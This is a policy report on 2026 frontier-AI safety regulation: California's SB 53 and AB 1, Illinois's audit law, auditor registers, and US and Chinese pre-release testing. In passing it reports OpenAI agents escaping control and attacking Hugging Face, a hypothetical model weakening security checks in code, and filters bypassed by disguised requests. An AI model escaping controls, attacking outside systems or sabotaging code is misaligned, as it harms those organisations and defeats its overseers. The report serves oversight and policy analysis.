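*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, also supports amending it. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a state agency to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that would cover losses of control. Bauer-Kahan has introduced AB 1, a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk to a single death or serious injury.

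The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to report certain events whether or not they cause harm, including the theft of unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack, and a model's escape from its developer's controls. A developer can recognise these events in its logs without first estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The institute would also extend the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including unreleased ones, and let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony.

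A wider definition would produce many more reports. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If several developers reported at that rate, the Office of Emergency Services would need technical staff to tell a harmless escape from an early sign of something worse. Hiring them seems justified, because these less serious events are the best available evidence of what might later cause a disaster.

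The complaint also involves a problem that a new definition would not solve. OpenAI says it discovered the loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report, or may never have to. The institute therefore proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

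### Do developers follow their frameworks?

Public evidence on this is limited and comes mostly from disputes about OpenAI. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, for a model with this rating, and that the company had not applied them.

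OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that also had a high degree of autonomy, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and that OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law.

The dispute shows how vague wording can protect a developer. OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it to its own product, and explained afterwards what it had meant. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking developers to rewrite unclear passages before they have to apply them, or by interpreting those passages in the way that better protects the public. SB 53 does not expressly provide for either.

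In November 2026, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a provision on public nuisance. The caption does not cite SB 53, but that law may still become relevant because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law.

Some of the allegations still resemble breaches of SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards. It may have sued under older laws because SB 53 provides only for a financial penalty, except in whistleblower cases, and the state is asking for an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

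The investigation before the suit suggests that the state has difficulty checking a developer's account. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded information about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

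Other developers may have had such problems too. OpenAI's incidents are well known partly because it published many of them and because its agents attacked outside organisations that noticed. Another company could have had similar failures on its own computers and kept them confidential without breaking SB 53.

### Is mandated transparency enough?

John Bailey defends the state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A law written around chatbot filters, for instance, would have been little use against hundreds of agents coordinating an attack. Under a framework, the developer can update its tests within weeks, but it can also weaken them just as quickly.

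*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, starts from a similar dilemma. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. The report proposes letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. It treats SB 53 as a critical first step and says that California must strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

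The authors know the subject well, but some have a stake in it. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also worked on the 2025 California report that first proposed "trust but verify". One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

Critics reply that SB 53 relies on trust in developers and leaves out much of the verification. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* quoted the same California report against the law, including its warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". The report's example was the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding of smoking despite the available evidence. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, said that the law may have made Californians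 "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project makes the more basic objection that the law requires very little. Johnston told Fortune that a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it, and not violate it. That describes the framework duty fairly, but leaves out the incident reports and whistleblower protections. Public criticism may discourage the largest companies from publishing an empty framework, but it has less influence on a developer that doesn't mind a poor reputation for safety.

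The events of 2026 support the critics on verification more than they undermine Bailey's case for flexible rules. California's main difficulty was finding out what had happened and whether OpenAI had kept its promises, and a detailed list of compulsory safeguards would not have solved that. The EU code partly remedies vague promises, because its measurable tiers let an outsider check whether a model has reached one. A company could still define its tiers so that no model reaches them for years. The AI Office could notice this, because it receives every signatory's framework and can compare the limits companies set.

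## Independent audits in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require an outside auditor to check whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the public learns this mainly from the developers themselves. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The first audits are more than a year away, so the best evidence on how well they might work comes from audits of factory pollution in India and hiring software in New York City.

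### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days to hire one. The duty to have a framework starts on the same date, so the first auditors will have little history to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

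The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few candidates will qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

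Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require them to read sensitive material on its premises and prohibit them from taking notes or making copies. The Act doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. It also doesn't clearly entitle auditors to test a model, because "materials" could mean only documents and records.

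The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires developers to publish and follow a framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit need not cover them. The auditor does review some incident procedures, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework. But an auditor could approve those procedures without checking whether the developer told the state about a particular incident.

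The Act does not define "substantially complied". Suppose a framework promises a safety review before every release, and the developer skips the review for one of the 12 versions it releases in a year. One auditor might find that the developer substantially complied, with a single deviation, while another might find that it did not because the unreviewed version was its most capable. This choice matters less because the Act requires the auditor to describe and explain every material deviation, so readers should learn about the skipped review either way. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority to enforce it.

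The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect matters such as trade secrets and security, and must describe and justify them. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply. The Act exempts from public records requests any unredacted copies the state holds, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

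A bad audit report does not block a model's release, but the attorney general can seek a civil penalty if a developer breaks its own framework. The auditor's list of deviations would be an obvious place to start looking for violations.

### Compliance and safety

An Illinois auditor compares what a developer does with what it promised. In the earlier example, two developers' filters both block 97% of test requests for help with weapons. The auditor would report a deviation by the developer that promised 99%, while the one that promised only "suitable safeguards" would probably pass. If that developer's filter blocked only 60%, the auditor could question whether it was suitable, but the Act does not require the auditor to measure the percentage.

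Safety testers try to get dangerous help from the model and may discover a problem that the framework doesn't cover. A compliance audit can examine things that testers would not learn from the model's answers, such as whether managers overruled the safety team or how the company uses unreleased models internally.

Findings about compliance also stay valid longer than findings about performance. If an auditor establishes that a developer followed its release procedure in March, that will still be true in December, but a filter that blocked 97% of requests in March may block a different share by April. Yearly audits are therefore better suited to checking compliance than performance.

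Anthropic, which supported the Illinois bill along with OpenAI, has proposed a review closer to a safety assessment. Its June 2026 proposal, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would give an independent evaluator access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish its own review, including whether it disagreed with the developer's risk estimate, so a developer could not satisfy the evaluator merely by meeting weak commitments.

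### California's two laws

California legislators repeatedly tried to require AI audits, in bills on frontier models, health care, automated decisions and chatbots, but none of these requirements had become law by July 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations. The groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and argued that auditors needed common standards, credentials, and legal and reputational consequences for misconduct. They were partly arguing against new duties for their own members, but Latham & Watkins' doubts about the number of qualified auditors support their claim about supply.

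On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws intended to build up the AI auditing profession, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. Neither law requires frontier developers to have an audit. SB 1119, signed the same month, requires audits for companion chatbots.

SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, called "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements and the criteria for choosing auditors. These must cover technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. The law sets no date for the first designation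 and expressly does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations.

A developer might hire an auditor anyway to help defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose a family sues because a chatbot gave instructions that led to a fatal poisoning. The developer could show that an auditor had tested its filter, but the court would also have to consider any reply from the family that the test was too easy or that the developer later weakened the filter.

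An early version of the bill would have protected developers much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified the model at the time of the injury, and the injured person would have had to rebut that presumption. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The enacted version reduces both incentives.

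The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registering auditors provide their qualifications, the standards they apply and a description of their procedures. They don't have to pass an examination, so registration doesn't show whether their work is good.

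AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's. Auditors may not examine systems they helped design, or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the company being audited in the previous 12 months. People conducting an audit may not negotiate for a job with the company until the audit is over. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from most of these rules.

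Auditors must also disclose what they could not examine, including important gaps in access. This could be useful if, for example, a developer withheld its logs. However, the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

| | Illinois Act | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Requires yearly audits | Creates a state designation for expert auditors | Creates a compulsory register of auditors |
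| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No |
| May the audited company pay? | Yes, but not according to the result | Yes, but not according to the result | Yes, if the payment is reasonable |
| Who receives the audit report? | The developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | No rule | The audited company |
| Main deadline | January 2028 | January 2028 for the criteria | January 2029 |

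Other legislators are considering a similar approach. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In June 2026, two members of Congress published a draft bill that would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. A federal centre would receive the results and could revoke an auditor's licence.

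### What a thorough audit would need

Neither state specifies how deeply an auditor must investigate. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that are useful for judging the depth of an audit.

In a limited audit, a small team with black-box access tests one system and interviews key staff. The team largely trusts what the company says about everything else, such as how it trained the model, so the audit provides little evidence about the company's other systems.

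For moderate assurance, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the developer's tests, reads release checklists, and asks staff in different departments how they make decisions in practice. It also confirms that the audited model and the public one are the same by comparing statistical patterns in their answers. An auditor at this level could conclude that the developer followed its release procedure for a particular model.

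At the high level, several auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and check the company's use of computing power for signs of undisclosed training. The company can't pay the auditors directly, and a separate oversight body receives their full reports.

Very high assurance adds several independently selected teams and physical tests on samples of the computer hardware. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

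An Illinois audit would fall between the limited and moderate levels. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must assess internal controls, which resembles the organisational part of a moderate audit. But without a clear right to test models, the auditor could not independently reproduce the developer's results.

Illinois requires only a yearly audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring and extra reviews after releases and incidents to keep findings current, but Illinois requires neither. They also want companies to warn the auditor of planned changes, and they say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do.

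### Example: auditing a weapons filter

Suppose a developer claims that "our filter blocks weapons requests" and hires an auditor to check this at the moderate level. The claim is too vague to test, so the auditor first asks which weapons and products it covers and what share of requests the filter blocks. They agree on a more precise claim that the filter blocks at least 99% of requests for practical help with making chemical or biological weapons, in every version of the chatbot that the public can use.

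Before testing, the auditor writes down its method and what would count as failure, so that neither side can change the criteria after seeing the results. The auditor also writes its own test messages, which the developer agrees not to read, keep or train on. It adds distinctive marker text to the messages, which could later help show whether the developer trained on them.

Next, the auditor finds every place where the filter should be running, because the developer's main app may use the latest filter while a version sold to other companies uses an older one. The auditor sends some messages through ordinary customer accounts, in case the developer applies a stricter filter to accounts it knows belong to auditors.

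Assume the results are as follows:

| Test | Messages | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for help with weapons | 2,000 | 1,980 | 99% |
| The same requests, disguised or translated | 2,000 | 1,740 | 87% |
| Harmless questions from biology students | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The developer could truthfully advertise the 99%, but people who want to make a weapon are likely to try disguised requests as well as direct ones. The auditor therefore finds that the claim is true for direct requests and false for disguised ones. The auditor includes the harmless questions because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the first two tests.

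The auditor then turns the filter off and repeats the requests. The 260 disguised messages that got through are a serious problem if the model gives expert instructions, but matter less if its answers are useless. The auditor also reruns the developer's own test and gets the 99.4% score the company reported, but finds that the company had left out all messages in languages other than English.

Finally, the auditor examines who can change the filter. The auditor finds in the logs that an engineer relaxed the threshold for two weeks in August after customers complained about blocked questions. The company's rules required the safety team's approval, but there is no record of it. Test messages sent in October could not have revealed this.

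The developer may correct factual errors in the draft report, but the auditor decides what to conclude. The published report lists the products, filter settings and dates that the findings cover, and anything the auditor couldn't examine.

An auditor who checked only what Illinois requires might report the missing approval, because it broke the company's rules. The auditor would report the 87% result only if they had been allowed to run the test and the result contradicted a commitment in the company's framework.

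### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the filter example, the developer could hire someone else the next year if it disliked the report. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much this kind of dependence affects auditors. Since 1996, Gujarat had required many polluting factories to commission yearly environmental audits from auditors they chose and paid themselves. The state limited how many years in a row an auditor could work for the same factory, and it could bar auditors who filed false reports.

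*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 factories. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new audit system, and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers measured the pollution again at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

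Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine particles such as soot), but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

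The trial is strong evidence that auditors paid by the companies they examine can be badly biased, and that a different system can make them more honest. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the trial doesn't show which change was most important, and central payment alone might have achieved less.

Audits of frontier AI may produce different results. Gujarat's auditors worked for hundreds of factories that attracted little public attention, while journalists and researchers will read audits of OpenAI and Anthropic. But a lenient AI auditor would be harder to expose, because whether a company "substantially complied" is a matter of judgement. An engineer can show that an auditor was wrong about a chimney's emissions by measuring them again.

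### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 tested whether companies would commission and publish audits at all. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have had an independent bias audit within the previous year and publish a summary of it. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For the ranking software in the EU example, the auditor would report a ratio of 0.85 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low one is not itself a violation.

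In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such tools. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that concludes its recruiters make the final decision can publish nothing, and outsiders then cannot tell whether it needed an audit. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

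New York City did little to check whether companies were complying. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller examined the first two years of enforcement by the city's consumer protection department. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two. It also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, helpline workers sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

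Few applicants know that software ranked them, let alone that its audit is missing, so complaints were likely to be rare. California's register has a similar weakness, because under AB 1405 the state can investigate an auditor only after someone reports misconduct. Illinois is less exposed to null compliance. Only a handful of companies have enough revenue and computing power to fall under its law, and from 2027 they must also file a yearly disclosure statement. The attorney general can compare the list of filers with the audits the companies publish.

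The New York evidence shows that a company may have more control over whether an audit happens than over what the auditor finds. Neither study repeated the bias calculations, so they provide little evidence about whether paid auditors were too lenient.

### Are independence rules and reputation enough?

Supporters of audits paid for by developers compare them to financial audits. The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors risk their reputation whenever they approve a company's accounts, and that a single fraud can destroy an audit firm. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. An AI auditor that missed an obvious danger could similarly lose its other clients. Illinois strengthens this incentive by requiring the lead auditor to sign the report, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures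 have improved financial audits.

Arthur Andersen's reputation did not stop it from approving Enron's accounts. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Reputation can deter an auditor only if someone is likely to discover its mistakes. In Gujarat, false reports were common until researchers began repeating the auditors' measurements. A redacted report on a frontier developer gives outsiders little to check.

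Independence rules didn't prevent the false reports in Gujarat either. Rules such as those in Illinois and California can exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer or helped design its filter, but not one who hopes for another contract. This hope may be stronger in frontier AI because auditors have so few possible clients. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. A specialist firm with five clients paying equal fees would receive 20% of its fees from each.

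Of the Gujarat reforms, central payment would be easier to copy than random assignment, which requires a large enough pool of qualified auditors. That pool may not exist by 2028. Illinois already divides the cost of administering its law among large frontier developers, and legislators could amend the Act to collect audit fees in the same way. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators.

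Rechecks could start soonest, because they need only a second team to repeat part of an audit. To recheck a filter, that team could send it several hundred new messages and compare the results with the original audit's. AB 1405 helps by requiring auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, but neither Illinois nor California requires anyone to review it routinely.

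## Government tests before release and evaluators inside companies

Illinois relies on auditors whom developers choose and pay. A government can instead examine AI models itself, by testing them before release or by placing its own evaluators inside companies. The US federal government has tested some unreleased models since 2024 under voluntary agreements with developers, and in 2026 it also began to influence how companies release their models. China has required a security assessment for public chatbots since 2023. California legislators are considering a bill, AB 1, that would put state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers.

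### The American arrangement of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. Under a clause quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

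Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, the public version of Mythos. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably identify which users were foreign nationals. Customers regained access on 1 July.

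On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI added that it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on general sale on 9 July.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner has worked on technology policy, makes the same argument and describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. Developers can legally release a model without a review. But the government had already forced one company to withdraw its best models, so another could reasonably expect trouble if it refused a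 request to delay a release.

A normal licensing system also gives applicants published criteria and a way to appeal. In October, Conner reported that the government still had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would affect bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which also test models before release. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described the export control letter to Anthropic as "standardless" and based on disputed technical facts. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cited research that casts doubt on whether export control law was meant to cover AI models.

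Keeping the benchmark's questions secret makes sense because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them, but that doesn't justify keeping the pass mark secret. The government could announce, for example, that it will ask for a limited release if a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, and still not reveal which networks it uses in the test. Without such a statement, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI by the same standard, or what a developer must fix to get approval.

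The benchmark may outlast the current arrangement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The benchmark would still cover only cyberattacks. A 30-day review is also about as long as the limited audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, which can easily miss concealment.

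In December, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### China's filing system

China's 2023 Interim Measures, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The provider submits its assessment report with supporting documents, including its user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.

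A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, tells providers what to test, and China has since issued a national standard based on it. It lists 31 risks. Some are political, such as inciting the overthrow of the state, while others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. Unlike the American framework, it has public pass marks:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
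|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test has the same purpose as the harmless biology questions in the audit example. The provider can run these tests itself or hire someone else to run them. It also writes the questions, so the pass marks would be easy to meet if nobody else checked. But the *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials were also asking companies' models large numbers of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects.

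After launch, the provider must repeat its own assessment whenever it makes an important update to the model, and it is expected to keep its keywords and test questions current. If the provider discovers illegal content, it must stop producing that content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. How often it must reassess the model depends on which updates count as important, much as duties under EU law depend on what counts as a "substantial modification".

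In China, as in the United States, a filing is formally a notification, but a Chinese provider cannot launch its service until the authorities accept the filing. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, warns that the American system could develop the same way. A government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety. For example, China's list of risks to test for includes political dissent as well as discrimination.

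The pass marks are also poorly suited to catastrophic risks. A model can answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass, which may be tolerable for insults but not for instructions for making a biological weapon. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference study recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, and keep the ability to take over from the system, roll it back or shut it down.

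### Harm before release

Neither government's test would have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release, so a review before release would not have covered it. China's Interim Measures similarly exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

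GPT-5.6 Sol, whose series the government had just asked OpenAI to release in stages, was also involved. This does not prove that the government's review was poor. Officials can use a benchmark to learn that a model is good at hacking and then limit who may buy it, but the agents in July were working for OpenAI itself, in a test with inadequate barriers. To discover that kind of problem, someone has to be able to see how a company uses its models before customers get access to them.

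### California's AB 1

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would amend SB 53, on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text, that the bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 computing operations, the figure the EU uses.

AB 1's strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of the bill. SB 53 uses annual revenue instead. AB 1 would cover a company that spends billions on training a powerful model but has not yet sold anything, while SB 53's main duties would not apply to it.

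AB 1 would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and again before releasing it. Mowshowitz notes that the bill adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to the list of catastrophic risks. Developers would have to address severe threats as well as assess them, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

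Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, lets its engineers use it from April to write code for the next model, and releases it in July. The federal review would begin in June at the earliest. SB 53 requires a public report in July and, before that, only confidential summaries of any internal assessments the company chose to make. AB 1 would require the company to complete an assessment before the engineers got access in April. If the model tended to weaken security checks in the code it wrote, that assessment would be the last chance to find out before the code entered the company's systems.

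The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large developers. An evaluator in the example could confirm that the assessment was finished before April, ask the engineers how they used the model, and compare the company's account with its logs. The company could not pick a lenient evaluator, which it could do under the Illinois law. The reforms in the Gujarat trial also stopped factories from choosing their own auditors.

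AB 1 would also require faster reporting and allow the state to issue emergency orders. Developers would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the definition of such an incident would include the losses of control that occurred in summer 2026. Deadlines do not help if the company has not noticed the incident, as happened at first with the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator who could read the logs might have noticed sooner, but hundreds of agents produce far more records than a few people can read, so evaluators would need monitoring software and the right to run it on the company's systems.

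California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor of the bill, and Mowshowitz lists the speaker of the Assembly as a co-author. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have praised it in a personal capacity. Mowshowitz also endorses it but expects legislators to fix technical problems in the text.

Hashim and colleagues describe a federal proposal that goes further, the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. Under the bill, government evaluators inside companies would test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Two other bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification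 organisations instead of government testers. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, which would turn the current informal arrangement into a licensing law.

### Anthropic's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar a month before AB 1. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that evaluators could study the model before it could influence its successor.

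California is considering a comparable delay in another bill, SB 27. According to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the largest developers could not use a model to automate frontier research for a set period after changing it. They could still train it, test it, sell it or use it for safety work. The delay would be hard to verify from outside, because a request for help with research code looks much like a request for help with a safety tool. Newsweek reports that SB 27 would also require developers to disclose each month how they divide their computing resources between research, safety and customers, and that an independent party would verify these disclosures.

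David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often in ways that hurt smaller competitors. The largest developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a newcomer. They would also help to train the few qualified evaluators, who might come to regard the largest companies' practices as normal. But a wait of 60 to 90 days would set back the leading companies most, since they gain most from using their newest models in research. A spending threshold such as AB 1's would also exempt most start-ups.

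The charge is stronger against a confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and *Politico* published on 16 October 2026. The bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. The government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

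The requirement of imminent risk would have been difficult to meet. If government testers found that a model gave expert instructions for growing a dangerous virus, but knew of nobody who planned to use them, the danger would be serious. Yet a judge might not consider it imminent until someone had started to use the instructions, and by then the model could have been public for months. In a June 2026 essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei had proposed a lower bar. He wrote that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment found to present "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

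Legislators could let officials block a model that fails a published standard, and let the developer challenge the decision before a judge soon afterwards. Anthropic's experience with the export controls showed that this protection matters. A court can provide it without requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe.

| Arrangement | Who examines the model | When | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
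| US framework of 2026 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release | Nobody under the order; the government has used export controls and informal pressure |
| China's filing system | The provider, then officials | Before public launch and after important updates | The Cyberspace Administration |
| AB 1 (introduced) | The developer, overseen by state-assigned evaluators | Before internal use and before release | The state, by emergency order |
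| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | Before internal use and before release | The commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators without a licence | Not comparable, as Anthropic is revising the text | A court, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

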